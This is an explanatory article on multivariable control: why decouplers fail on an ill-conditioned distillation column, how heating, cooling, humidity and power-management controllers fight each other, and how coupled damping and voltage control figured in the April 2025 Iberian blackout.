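The diagonal entries depend on the relative gain λ and the relative errors in the two flows, Δ₁ and Δ₂. The first entry is 1 + Δ₂ + λ(Δ₁ − Δ₂) and the second is 1 + Δ₁ − λ(Δ₁ − Δ₂). Equal errors do little harm, because λ multiplies only the difference between them. But λ is 35 here, so errors of +1.5% in the first flow and −1.5% in the second are enough to reverse the sign of the second entry.

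To raise the top product from 99.0% to 99.1% light component without changing the bottom product, the decoupler commands 3.99 more units of reflux and 3.94 more of boilup for every 100 units of feed. The difference of 0.05 units determines how the feed divides between the two products. With the actuator errors, the flows rise by 4.79 and 3.15 units instead, and the difference is 1.64 units, about 32 times too large.

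In the simulation with perfect actuators, the top composition moved smoothly to its new setpoint with a time constant of 1.43 minutes, and the bottom composition stayed still. With actuator errors, both compositions rose by about six times the requested change before they settled. In the example, the top product would reach about 99.6% and the light component in the bottom product would rise from 1.0% to about 1.6%. A second simulation changed both setpoints in the same direction, mostly along the strong direction of the column, and the errors degraded the response less.

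The compositions eventually settle because the eigenvalues of the matrix, 1.2 and 0.8, are both positive. But the relative gain of the decoupled system is now about −198, so the pair of loops has lost its integrity. If the operators switch off the top controller, the gain in the bottom loop becomes −12.8 instead of the 1 its designer expected, and the bottom controller drives the composition away from its setpoint. Engineers add a decoupler to make loops independent, but here the bottom loop is unstable unless the top loop is running.

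### How the controllers compared

Skogestad and colleagues also simulated two separate PI loops with no decoupler. The actuator errors barely affected them, but their speed depended heavily on the direction of the change. The time constant was 0.21 minutes in the strong direction and 30 minutes in the weak one, so raising the purity of the top product alone took a long time.

A few simulations can miss the worst combination of errors, so the study also calculated each controller's structured singular value, a worst-case score. The calculation allowed errors of up to 20% in slow changes and larger errors in fast ones. A score below 1 means the controller meets the performance requirement for every permitted error.

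| Flows adjusted | Controller | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Reflux and boilup | Decoupler | 5.78 |
| Reflux and boilup | Decoupler with its best gain | 3.29 |
| Reflux and boilup | Two separate PI loops | 1.70 |
| Reflux and boilup | Numerically optimized controller | 1.06 |
| Distillate and boilup | Decoupler | 0.97 |
| Distillate and boilup | Decoupler with a lower gain | 0.63 |
| Distillate and boilup | Two separate PI loops | 1.14 |

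Cutting the decoupler's gain to a fifth did not fix it. The separate loops were too slow to meet the requirement even with perfect actuators, but they scored far better than the decoupler. The optimized controller nearly met the requirement and compensated only slightly for the column's strong and weak directions. Its condition number at low frequency was 2.1, compared with 141.7 for the decoupler.

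Changing which flows the controllers adjust helped more than any change to the controllers themselves. In the second arrangement, the controllers set the distillate flow and the boilup, and a separate level controller adjusts the reflux to keep the condenser's drum from emptying or overflowing. The distillate flow directly determines how the feed divides, so an error in the boilup can't upset the division. With errors of +20% and −20%, the diagonal entries of the decoupled system are 0.98 and 1.02, and the off-diagonal entries are about 0.2.

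This second arrangement is still ill-conditioned, with a condition number of 70.8, but its relative gain is only 0.45. A high condition number therefore doesn't by itself rule out using a decoupler. Skogestad and Morari conclude that engineers should never use a decoupler on a process with large relative gains.

The linear model is very simple, and a real column is strongly nonlinear. Skogestad and Morari (1988), in *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column*, therefore studied the arrangement with reflux and boilup more realistically. The static decoupler was again unacceptable, and the simple PI loops were again robust but slow to return to steady state. The original model later became a shared test problem for controller design. Lundström, Skogestad and Doyle (1999), in *Two-degree-of-freedom controller design for an ill-conditioned distillation process using µ-synthesis*, found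 a controller that met every objective of a 1991 version of the problem, using a method that takes the errors into account from the start.

### Why inversion fails, and when coupling helps

The column's gain in the weak direction is 0.0139, so a decoupler has to move the flows by 72 units to correct one unit of error in that direction. It does this through large, nearly equal changes in reflux and boilup. If one flow moves 20% too far and the other 20% too little, about 14 of the 72 units end up in the strong direction, where the gain is 1.972. The unwanted change is then about 28 times the requested one, a factor equal to the 20% error multiplied by the condition number.

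Decoupling is less risky when the actions have clearly different effects. In the shower, a static decoupler with the same 20% errors leaves both direct effects at exactly 1. A request for an extra litre also changes the temperature by 0.4 °C, which the temperature controller can correct. Inversion fails on the column because its two actions have nearly the same effects, and separating those effects takes large moves in both.

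Actuator errors are a more serious objection to the decoupler than errors in the gain matrix, because actuator errors are always present. If the four gains could vary independently, errors of 0.7% in each would be enough to leave the matrix without an inverse. But Skogestad and colleagues point out that the gains of a real column vary together, so this doesn't happen.

Skogestad and Morari find one-way decouplers much less sensitive to actuator errors, but on this column that depends on the speed of the loops. If a one-way decoupler keeps the bottom controller from disturbing the top product, the controller's effect on the bottom product is only −0.031 per unit of command, and the 20% errors change it to +0.40. In the linear model, the two loops remain stable only if the bottom loop is at least about 11 times slower than the top one.

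Sometimes the coupling is useful, and a decoupler would remove its benefit. The lecture notes *Design of Multi-loop control systems* describe a test for this, the relative disturbance gain, which Stanley, Marino-Galarraga and McAvoy introduced in 1985. It is the change in a flow needed to cancel a disturbance when both loops are working, divided by the change needed when only that flow's own loop is working. For a disturbance along the column's strong direction, the ratio is about 0.5 for both flows, so each has to move only about half as far when both loops are working. This happens because the disturbance pushes both compositions the same way and each controller's correction helps the other.

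The ratio of accumulated error with separate loops to that with ideally decoupled ones is this ratio multiplied by a factor for the more cautious tuning that coupled loops need. The notes put the factor between 1 and 2 for relative gains above 1, so separate loops would accumulate between half as much error as decoupled ones and about the same amount. For a disturbance along the weak direction, the controllers work against each other, and separate loops compare much less favourably.

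Decoupling has a further drawback in processes that at first respond in the wrong direction, as when the temperature dips before it rises. *Multivariable Feedback Control* warns that a decoupler generally adds more of this behaviour to the controlled system, which limits how fast its loops can safely work.

### One optimizer for all the variables

Model predictive control (MPC) coordinates all the actions with a single optimizer. At regular intervals, the controller measures the process and uses a model to predict what different sequences of future actions would do. It chooses the sequence with the lowest cost that keeps every valve and flow within its limits, and carries out only the first step. At the next interval, it measures again and repeats the calculation. A simple cost is

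cost = Σ (predicted error)² + r · Σ (change in action)²

where the sums run over all the quantities, all the actions and a fixed number of future steps. Each term can have its own weight. The first sum is the shower agent's reward with its sign reversed. The difference is that a predictive controller has a model of the process and an explicit list of limits.

The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* describes model predictive control as the advanced control method that the process industries use most, and lists its explicit handling of limits as a main advantage. The calculation can be large. *Quantifying the potential benefits of constrained control for a large scale system* gives an example in which planning 50 actions over 10 steps produces 500 unknowns and at least 1,000 constraints at every interval.

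The penalty r limits how strongly the controller acts in weak directions. In a simplified case with one step, no lag and no active limits, the controller corrects a fraction σ²/(σ² + r) of the error along a direction with singular value σ. For the column with r = 0.01, that is 99.7% along the strong direction and 1.9% along the weak one. Suppose the target for the top composition rises by one unit. With perfect actuators, the controller's first move raises the composition by 0.40. With the 20% errors, the controller's first move raises it by 0.66, while a decoupler's would change it by 14.8.

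This protection slows corrections along the weak direction. At 1.9% a step, half of the error remains after 36 steps. Designers can also set a threshold and have the controller ignore errors along any direction whose singular value falls below it. In the column, the controller would then hold the overall balance between the products but would not try to make both purer at once. With no penalty, no threshold and no active limits, the optimizer would invert the model and be as sensitive to actuator errors as the decoupler.

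The optimizer also needs a model that is accurate in the weak direction, which ordinary experiments reveal little about. If engineers vary reflux and boilup independently, the strong direction dominates the measurements, so they also need to vary the two flows together. *Distributed Control of an Ill-Conditioned Non-Linear Process Using Control Relevant Excitation Signals* (2023) found that a sum of correlated and uncorrelated test signals can excite such a column better.

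### Current practice on distillation columns

In *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control*, Skogestad (2006) argues that most columns don't need a decoupler. He recommends a fast loop that uses the boilup to hold the temperature at one well-chosen tray. Temperature only roughly indicates composition, but a thermometer responds much faster than the gas chromatographs that usually measure purity. Slower controllers then correct the two compositions by adjusting the reflux and the temperature setpoint. If the temperature loop is fast enough, the steady-state relative gain of the remaining problem can fall from 35 to less than 2.

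The temperature loop also keeps disturbances from spreading. Skogestad reports calculations for a similar column under various feed disturbances. On a relative scale, the compositions drifted by 63.4 when reflux and boilup were fixed, compared with 1.22 when reflux and the temperature of one tray were fixed.

He also concludes that the earlier literature, including several of his own papers, had put too much weight on which pair of flows the composition controllers adjust, because a fast temperature loop removes much of the difference between pairs. The relative gain of 35 also exaggerates the coupling between fast loops. A change in reflux affects the top of a real column at once but takes a few minutes to reach the bottom, so the relative gain approaches 1 for rapid changes. The 1988 model has no such delay, and its relative gain is 35 at every speed.

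Some plants can avoid the problem by controlling only one purity. If energy is cheap, the most profitable policy may be to run the boilup as high as the column allows, control only the more valuable product, and let the other come out purer than necessary. AIChE's *Best Practices in Column Control Distilled* (2023) offers guidance on when controlling both purities is justified and when to consider MPC.

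When engineers use MPC on a column, it usually sits above the fast loops and adjusts their setpoints. *Multivariable Feedback Control* recommends that each layer respond at least about five times faster than the one above it, so that retuning one layer hardly affects the other. A single optimizer for the whole plant would perform best in theory, but it has the drawbacks of any single controller, and the textbook also lists poor robustness and resistance from operators. Skogestad's 2023 review argues that MPC can't solve every control problem and that simple elements, such as ratio calculations and loops layered by speed, can control complex processes with limited information about them.

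## Controllers that fight in buildings and data centres

Adjusting two purities separately on the distillation column required large opposing moves in reflux and boilup. Two controllers can also make large opposing moves when regulating a single quantity, where the moves serve no purpose. Engineers call this fighting. It is easy to miss because the quantity can stay steady while the equipment works harder and harder.

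### A heater and a cooler in one room

Suppose that a room has a heating loop with a setpoint of 22 °C and a cooling loop with a setpoint of 21 °C. Both use integral action only, with a gain of 0.1. If T is the room temperature, the heating output h and the cooling output c change at these rates:

h′ = 0.1 · (22 − T)

c′ = 0.1 · (T − 21)

The room responds only to the difference between the outputs, h − c, so its temperature can settle only when that difference stops changing. This happens when 22 − T equals T − 21, so the temperature settles at 21.5 °C. Each controller still has half a degree of error, so each output keeps growing by 0.05 per unit of time.

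Adding the two equations gives h′ + c′ = 0.1 · (22 − 21) = 0.1. The temperature cancels, so the total effort grows at the same rate whatever the temperature of the room. A lower gain only slows the growth, and a better controller wouldn't help, because a room can't be at 21 and 22 °C at once. The two controllers correspond to the case ab = 1 in the two-valve example, on the border between pairs that settle and pairs that diverge.

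The growth stops when the equipment reaches its limit, which engineers call saturation. Suppose one unit of output changes the room's eventual temperature by 1 °C, and the room would be at 18 °C with everything off. Neither output can exceed 10. The heater starts at 3.5 and the cooler at 0. After 130 units of time, the heater has reached 10 and the cooler 6.5, and the thermometer has shown 21.5 °C throughout. The cooler then rises to 7 and the room settles at 21 °C, with the heater supplying 10 units of heat to hold a temperature that requires only 3.

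Meanwhile, the heating controller keeps accumulating an error that the heater can't correct. This accumulation is called windup. After another 1,000 units of time, the controller's command reaches about 110. If the occupant then lowers the heating setpoint to 20 °C, which should end the fight, the heater stays at full power for about 1,000 more units while the command falls back to 10.

### Sensors that disagree

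Biased sensors can make the heating and cooling fight even when nobody has set the heating higher than the cooling. If a sensor reads b degrees above the true temperature T, a controller with setpoint r computes the error as r − (T + b), which equals (r − b) − T. This is the same error it would compute with an accurate sensor and a setpoint b degrees lower. Two loops both set to 21.5 °C will therefore fight just as above if the heating sensor reads half a degree low and the cooling sensor half a degree high.

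Accurate sensors can disagree too. Most data centres have several cooling units, and many also control relative humidity, which is the moisture in the air as a percentage of the most it can hold at its temperature. When air at 21 °C and 50% relative humidity warms to 24 °C, its relative humidity drops to about 42%, although it has lost no water. If two units draw in air with the same moisture content but at different temperatures, one can therefore read the humidity as too high and the other as too low.

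ENERGY STAR's *Make Humidification Adjustments*, a guide from the US government's energy-efficiency programme, describes how two nearby units work against each other. The first unit chills the air to condense moisture out of it, then reheats the air to keep the temperature up. The second unit detects that the air is too dry and adds steam. The steam warms the air, so the second unit has to cool it. The first unit then detects that the air is too humid, and the cycle begins again.

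### What the fighting costs

Mahdavi and Tschudi (2012), in *Wireless Sensor Network for Improving the Energy Efficiency of Data Centers*, measured this in a US Department of Agriculture data centre in St. Louis, which they chose because it was already well run. The moisture at the servers was within the recommended range, so the operators had no obvious reason to suspect a problem. But air was returning to the cooling units at different temperatures, and several units were working against each other to control humidity. Their tolerances of 5 to 13 percentage points around the setpoints were evidently too narrow for the differences between the units.

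In less than a day, the team switched off dehumidification and reheating, lowered the humidity setpoints from 46% to 30%, raised the temperature setpoints, and shut down three cooling units. Power for refrigeration and humidification fell from 93.0 to 39.9 kW, while the servers still drew 238 kW and the moisture stayed within its range. Including savings on fans, the data centre used 657 megawatt-hours less a year, a 17% reduction. Only part of this saving came from stopping the fighting, because the team also corrected overcooling and poor airflow.

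A measurement at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory comes closer to isolating the waste. *Wireless Sensors Improve Data Center Energy Efficiency* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2010) reports that when operators there turned off the humidifiers in the cooling units, the units' energy use fell by 28%, or about 148,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Humidity fell by just 2%, according to Greenberg's *Environmental Conditions for Data Centers* (2017), so most of the water from the humidifiers had probably been condensing on the cold coils of the same group of units.

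A steady temperature can also hide one controller's effect on its neighbour. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) simulates five days of heating in a two-zone building. An advanced controller in the first zone cuts that zone's heating cost by $1.83, partly by letting the temperature vary. The second zone's temperature is the same with or without the new controller, but its heating cost rises by $1.21. Metering only the first zone would show a saving of 18%, but the whole building saves about 1.5%.

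### Five power managers on the same servers

In data centres, software that manages electricity can fight as well. Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues (2008), in *No “Power” Struggles*, examined five kinds of power manager that companies could already buy:

| Manager | Purpose | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency controller | Match a server's speed to its workload | Processor clock speed |
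| Server manager | Keep a server within its power budget | Processor clock speed |
| Enclosure manager | Keep a cabinet of servers within its budget | The servers' budgets |
| Group manager | Keep a rack or data centre within its budget | The budgets of cabinets and servers |
| Virtual machine controller | Run the work on fewer servers | Which server does which work, and which servers are off |

The efficiency controller and the server manager both set the processor's clock speed. When a busy server exceeds its power budget, the server manager slows the processor. The efficiency controller then speeds it up again to meet demand, and the server can overheat.

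The virtual machine controller can create a less direct conflict by packing more work onto a group of servers than their power budget allows. The server managers then slow the processors, so the servers get less done. The virtual machine controller can wrongly treat this drop in output as spare capacity and pack in still more work.

Raghavendra and colleagues removed the first conflict by nesting one loop inside the other. The efficiency controller adjusts the processor's clock speed to keep utilization, the fraction of its capacity in use, near a target. If a server is 10% busy and the target is 75%, the controller lowers the clock speed, which reduces capacity and saves power. The server manager no longer sets the clock speed directly. When the server draws too much power, the manager raises the utilization target, and the efficiency controller slows the processor to meet it.

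The higher-level enclosure and group managers each assign a budget to every server, which uses the lowest of these and its own budget. The virtual machine controller receives the budgets and reports of any violations, and it corrects its utilization readings for the current clock speed. The five managers act at intervals of 1, 5, 25, 50 and 500 time units, with the efficiency controller fastest and the virtual machine controller slowest.

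To see when the two inner loops are stable, suppose that raising the utilization target by one unit lowers a server's power by s, and that the server manager raises the target by β for each unit of excess power. Each adjustment then multiplies the excess by 1 − βs, so the excess shrinks as long as β is between 0 and 2/s. This holds only if the efficiency controller reaches each new target before the server manager acts again. The proof covers only these two of the five managers.

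The researchers tested the design in simulations driven by activity records from 180 real servers. They compared it with the same five managers working independently, and measured everything relative to having no power management:

| Server model and budgets | Managers | Power saved | Performance lost | Server budget violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade A, standard | Coordinated | 64% | 3% | 5% |
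| Blade A, standard | Independent | 72% | 12% | 8% |
| Blade A, tightest | Coordinated | 46% | 2% | 2% |
| Blade A, tightest | Independent | 73% | 13% | 28% |
| Server B, standard | Coordinated | 57% | 6% | 7% |
| Server B, standard | Independent | 63% | 19% | 1% |

The independent managers reduced performance, but they saved more electricity in every case, so an operator who looked only at the power bill would have preferred them. Server B exceeded its budgets more often with coordination than without it. On Blade A, partial coordination, in which the independent managers always used the lowest clock speed that any of them requested, eliminated the violations, but performance still fell by 13%.

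The simulated violations were modest, partly because most of the servers were lightly loaded. Raghavendra and colleagues also ran an efficiency controller and a server manager, without coordinating them, on one real server in their laboratory. Under sustained heavy load, the server overheated and went into thermal failover.

*Dynamo*, a description of Facebook's power management system, notes that most earlier work on limiting power dealt with single servers or small groups, with decisions made locally. *Smart buildings as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) similarly found only one study that considered how its controller affected other building systems, although it warns that conflicting systems can respond to one another with "successively stronger control actions".

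### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is anti-windup, which stops a controller from accumulating error once its equipment is at a limit. Windup can happen even on an ordinary morning, when heating setpoints jump from their night values to their day values and every zone calls for full heat at once. In the example room, anti-windup would let the lower heating setpoint take effect immediately, and the cooler would be off after about 145 units of time instead of more than 1,000. But the heater would still run at full power against the cooler until someone changed the setpoint.

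A target band prevents heating and cooling from working against each other. If the heating setpoint is 21 °C and the cooling setpoint is 22 °C, the sum h′ + c′ becomes −0.1, and the total effort falls until at least one machine is off. Between the two setpoints, the room needs neither heating nor cooling. *MPC-Based Hierarchical Control of a Multi-Zone Commercial HVAC System* (2021) describes a standard zone controller with separate modes for heating, cooling and the band between them, and *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) calls such a range a zero energy band.

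Designers can also limit the setpoints' ranges so that they can't cross. In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a language model chooses heating and cooling setpoints for five zones of a simulated office every 15 minutes. The heating setpoints can't go above 23.25 °C and the cooling setpoints can't go below it. But if the model sets both to 23.25 °C, there is no gap between them, and on real equipment a small sensor error could make heating and cooling work against each other. The gap has to be wider than the largest disagreement between the sensors.

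The drawback of a band is that the controlled quantity varies within it. Many data centres have stopped humidifying with no ill effects, though engineers long thought letting humidity vary was risky. However, ENERGY STAR also cites a 2016 study that suggests damp air is a risk. Among more than a million disk drives in nine Microsoft data centres, those in the hot, humid locations with the highest indoor humidity failed at rates 107% to 260% above that of the best site. Where a wide band is unsafe, operators can instead reduce the disagreement between controllers. The bank BNY Mellon did this by switching its setpoints from relative humidity to dew point. Dew point is the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, and it doesn't change as air warms. After the switch, the bank's humidifiers ran 20% of the time, down from 80%.

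Another option is to use proportional control without integral action. Each output then depends only on the present error, so it can't keep growing. With a proportional gain of 10 and the original setpoints, the example room settles at 21.3 °C, with the heater at 6.7 and the cooler at 3.3, so the two still fight, but less. With a gain of 2, the cooler stays off and the fight ends, but the room settles at 20.7 °C, which is below both setpoints.

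Engineers use the term "droop" for this deliberate sag under load, and it is most useful when several machines push in the same direction. For example, two heaters might share the room, with sensor errors that make their effective setpoints 22.1 and 21.9 °C. Under integral control, the first heater gradually takes over all the heating and the second shuts off. Under proportional control with a gain of 5, they settle at 2.3 and 1.3 units, with the room at 21.6 °C. Power stations share load in the same way, with the grid's frequency in place of the temperature.

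A single master avoids both the fight and the sag, because only one controller accumulates error. Greenberg suggests coordinating humidity control centrally or leaving it to one cooling unit, and ENERGY STAR suggests using one unit in a small data centre or two that are far apart in a larger one. But if the master's sensor is wrong, no other controller will correct for it. A master may also be impractical when the equipment comes from different companies, which is why Raghavendra and colleagues decided against a central controller for their servers.

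Nested loops keep the separate controllers but give them different jobs and speeds. ASHRAE Guideline 36, a set of standard control sequences for buildings, works this way. Fast loops control each zone, while a slower one adjusts the temperature and pressure of the air they all receive. The slow loop moves its setpoints step by step towards lower energy use, and reverses when enough zones request more air or cooling. *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)* (Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues, 2026) collects results from 17 projects that reprogrammed existing equipment to use parts of the guideline. Energy use for heating, cooling and ventilation fell by 2% to 49%, with a median of 18%. Most of the data came from California, and the researchers did not independently check the savings each project reported. They warn that widespread sensor drift would undermine such savings.

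Nesting control loops adds delay, because the outer loop has to wait for the inner one. In the data centre design, a server can exceed its power budget for a while before the server manager's new target takes effect. This is acceptable for thermal limits, because heat takes time to build up. The delay may be too long for an electrical limit, so Raghavendra and colleagues allow for a separate, faster power limiter that sets the clock speed directly.

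## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the operators of Spain's grid took about twenty minutes to bring two oscillations under control, using measures that also raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage began to climb faster than anyone could correct by hand. Power plants disconnected one after another, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity in less than 90 seconds.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes this as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. The panel found many interacting causes, of which the conflict between damping and voltage was only one.

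### Frequency, voltage and damping

Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had three quantities to regulate, mostly with equipment that belonged to other companies:

| Quantity | Target | Automatic control | Operator's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 50 Hz | Power stations adjust their output; customers lose supply in an emergency | Order plants to produce more or less |
| Voltage | 375 to 435 kV on the 400 kV grid | Conventional plants absorb or supply reactive power | Switch reactors, start more plants |
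| Damping of power oscillations | Swings die out quickly | Stabilizers at some large plants | Reconnect lines, cut exports |

Frequency depends on the balance between generation and demand, and is nearly the same across continental Europe. Voltage varies from place to place and depends on reactive power. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains reactive power as energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its coils and capacitors without doing useful work. By convention, coils consume reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so plants have to control voltage locally.

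Damping matters because the grid links heavy spinning generators much as springs link weights. Generators in one region can swing against those in another, and power then surges back and forth between them. Engineers usually give the damping ratio of such a swing as a percentage.

Wind and solar plants generated about 70% of Spain's electricity that day. Most of them ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. That left ten conventional plants, fewer than usual, to respond to voltage, and few of these were in the south-west, where much of the wind and solar power was.

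### Two oscillations in twenty minutes

Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) reports that voltages were close to normal at noon and that an oscillation of about 0.6 Hz began at 12:03. The panel later put its frequency at 0.63 Hz. The oscillation lasted almost five minutes, and voltage swung by up to 30 kV in the worst-affected places. Meanwhile, the damping of a slower, Europe-wide oscillation at 0.2 Hz fell from 20% to 5%, which means each swing went from 28% to 73% of the size of the one before.

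The operator reconnected 400 kV lines, cut exports to France by 800 MW, and switched the direct-current link with France to a constant flow of 1,000 MW. The operator also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillation had lowered the average voltage. The oscillation returned at 12:16, and the operator disconnected more reactors.

At 12:19 the 0.2 Hz oscillation grew, with generators in Iberia swinging against those in eastern Europe. The voltage at one substation varied by up to 28 kV. The operator reconnected more lines, cut exports to France by another 500 MW, and ordered exports to Portugal to be cut by 545 MW. By 12:22 the oscillation had died out.

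In *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026) report that damping rose from near zero to about 6% in the first oscillation and about 4% in the second. They also tested two of the operator's methods, connecting more lines and reducing the power they carry, on a standard four-generator model. Increasing the number of connecting lines from two to four raised damping from 4.4% to 6.5%. With two lines, damping was 2.4% when they carried 517 MW and 4.9% when they carried 85 MW.

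It is less clear how much credit the operator deserves for ending the first oscillation. Red Eléctrica traced it to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz and says that it stopped once the plant's output steadied. The panel judged the operator's measures successful, but EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, argues that they treated symptoms and left the cause in place, which fits the oscillation's return at 12:16. EPRI also takes damping near zero as a sign that the measures were relatively ineffective, but it estimated the damping from periods during the oscillations, so the figure is weak evidence of what the measures had achieved by the end.

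### How damping raised the voltage

A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, which changes little, and consumes it in proportion to the square of its current. Suppose a line produces 80 units and consumes 100, so it absorbs 20. If the operator connects an identical line beside it, each carries half the current and consumes 25 units. Together the two lines produce 160 units and consume 50, so they supply 110 and push the voltage up. Cutting exports also pushes the voltage up, because it reduces the current. If the current in the single line falls by 20%, the line consumes only 64 units and supplies 16 instead of absorbing 20.

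The export cuts fell mainly on solar plants in the south, which had made the cheapest offers to reduce output. As these plants produced less power, they also absorbed less reactive power.

| Step | Effect on damping | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect lines | Raises it | Raises it at once |
| Cut exports | Raises it | Raises it gradually |
| Hold the direct-current link at constant power | Raises it | No direct effect |
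| Disconnect reactors | Raises it, through the higher voltage | Raises it |

This coupling helped during the oscillations, because the voltage was too low. When the oscillations stopped, they no longer lowered the voltage, but the lines stayed connected and exports stayed low. Voltages rose across the country from 12:22, and the operator began to reconnect reactors by hand.

Another conventional plant could have served both targets by absorbing reactive power and damping oscillations with its stabilizer. Red Eléctrica chose a gas plant in Andalusia that offered to start in an hour and a half, but the blackout happened before it could start.

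### From correction to reinforcement

At 12:32:00 the 400 kV grid was still below 420 kV, and Enlit, a trade publication, reports that no oscillation exceeded 0.02 Hz in size. The operator had met all three targets. The collapse then took 84 seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of generation |
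| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link disconnects, and the grid is dead |

The first reduction was partly a routine schedule change. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that it removed about 100 megavars of reactive absorption, assuming a typical power factor of 0.98. Megavars are the unit of reactive power. Smaller wind and solar units also cut their output or disconnected. The transformer near Granada then removed another 165 megavars of absorption.

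That transformer disconnected to protect equipment from overvoltage, although the 400 kV grid there was at only 417.9 kV. Protective relays often measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer. The transformer's ratio can be adjusted, but each step takes 30 seconds or more, so a ratio chosen for a lower grid voltage can leave the voltage on the plant's side too high.

Albustami and Taha give a simple test of whether one disconnection will immediately cause another:

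K = S · Q / (n · h)

Q is the reactive absorption lost, S is the rise in grid voltage that each lost megavar causes at a neighbouring plant, n is the ratio of the neighbour's transformer, and h is the margin left before the neighbour's relay acts. If K reaches 1, a relay without a delay disconnects the neighbour. If S is 0.02 kV per megavar and n is 1, losing 165 megavars of absorption raises the voltage by 3.3 kV, which disconnects a neighbour with a margin of 3 kV but not one with 10 kV. The earlier damping measures mattered because they had reduced h, and each disconnection reduced it further for the remaining plants.

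Two kinds of feedback were therefore acting on the voltage. When it rose, conventional plants were supposed to lower it by absorbing more reactive power. Protective relays responded to the rise by disconnecting plants that were absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further. A weaker form of this second feedback had probably begun before 12:32:57, as high voltage caused rooftop solar panels to switch off. Local networks then drew more power from the main grid, which reduced the load on some transmission lines and raised their voltage.

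The disconnection near Granada is the clearest turning point, but the next large disconnection came 19 seconds later. After 12:33:16, disconnections followed within about a second of each other, and the voltage kept rising without oscillating, like the temperature in the room with the backwards thermostat. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only automatic control by generators, power electronics and direct-current links could have limited the rise.

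Frequency control then added to the problem. The loss of so much generation lowered the frequency, and automatic systems disconnected customers to rebalance supply and demand. This reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage again. However, Bialek notes that blocking these systems wouldn't have prevented the blackout.

### How the plants controlled voltage

Spanish rules required conventional plants above 30 MW to adjust their reactive power according to a formula based on the local voltage. A plant met the requirement if at least 9 of its 12 samples in an hour were correct, and the operator calculated the required values only afterwards. The rules didn't say how fast a plant had to respond. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) adds that a plant faced no financial consequence for failing to meet the requirement.

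On the morning of the blackout, several plants matched the required value less than 75% of the time. The panel did not determine whether these plants had broken the rules, since some may have had exemptions. According to pv magazine, the operators also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power they needed and what the plants supplied.

Wind and solar plants did not help correct the voltage, because the rules required them to operate at a fixed power factor regardless of voltage. Trade associations quoted by pv Europe say renewable plants had no legal right to take part in voltage control. In Portugal, renewable plants above 1 MW do contribute to it, and no generator there disconnected before 12:33:18.

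At 12:32, the Spanish grid operator had about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity connected, and its staff couldn't switch on the rest in time. In France, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically.

Spain's voltage limits also left little margin. Portugal keeps its 400 kV grid below 420 kV, while Spain allowed 435 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 kV, so they could disconnect at the top of the grid's permitted range. Other plants had relays set below the required limits, and some of these relays acted instantly, with no delay to let a brief peak pass.

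### Coupling and missing capacity

Damping and voltage were coupled, and the operator's quick measures used up margin that was later needed to control voltage. But the grid could meet both targets at once, and did so for several minutes before 12:32. Unlike the two valve loops, the two kinds of control did not drive each other into growing swings.

The main weakness was a shortage of reactive power that could respond quickly. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves could have prevented the cascade. They would have absorbed the effect of the coupling without removing it. More inertia, the stored energy of heavy spinning machines, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

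Some of the missing capacity existed but could not respond quickly enough. Connecting a reactor along with each new line acts as a simple decoupler, because the reactor absorbs the reactive power the line produces. In Spain, operators had to decide when to connect reactors and switch them manually, and they had disconnected reactors earlier because voltage was low.

Non-compliance was a separate problem from the fixed power factor of renewable plants, which was a gap in the rules. Relays set below the required limits disconnected plants that should have stayed connected, and some conventional plants may not have controlled voltage as required.

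### The dispute over responsibility

The Spanish government published its own findings in June 2025. Its energy minister, Sara Aagesen, blamed both the operator's poor planning and generators that absorbed less reactive power than expected, pv magazine reported. The government's committee also found that some plants had disconnected "in an apparently improper manner", according to Balkan Green Energy News.

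Red Eléctrica rejects the criticism of its planning. It says that it had to prioritize damping during the oscillations, that its measures worked, and that voltages were within legal limits when plants began to disconnect. It mostly blames conventional plants that didn't control voltage properly, and the government partly agrees. According to Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*, Red Eléctrica's report and the government's both treat this failure as the primary cause.

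The generating companies blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. In June 2026 the head of their association, Aelec, said that on the day of the blackout Red Eléctrica had run the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the type that conventional plants provide, despite repeated warnings about voltage (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026).

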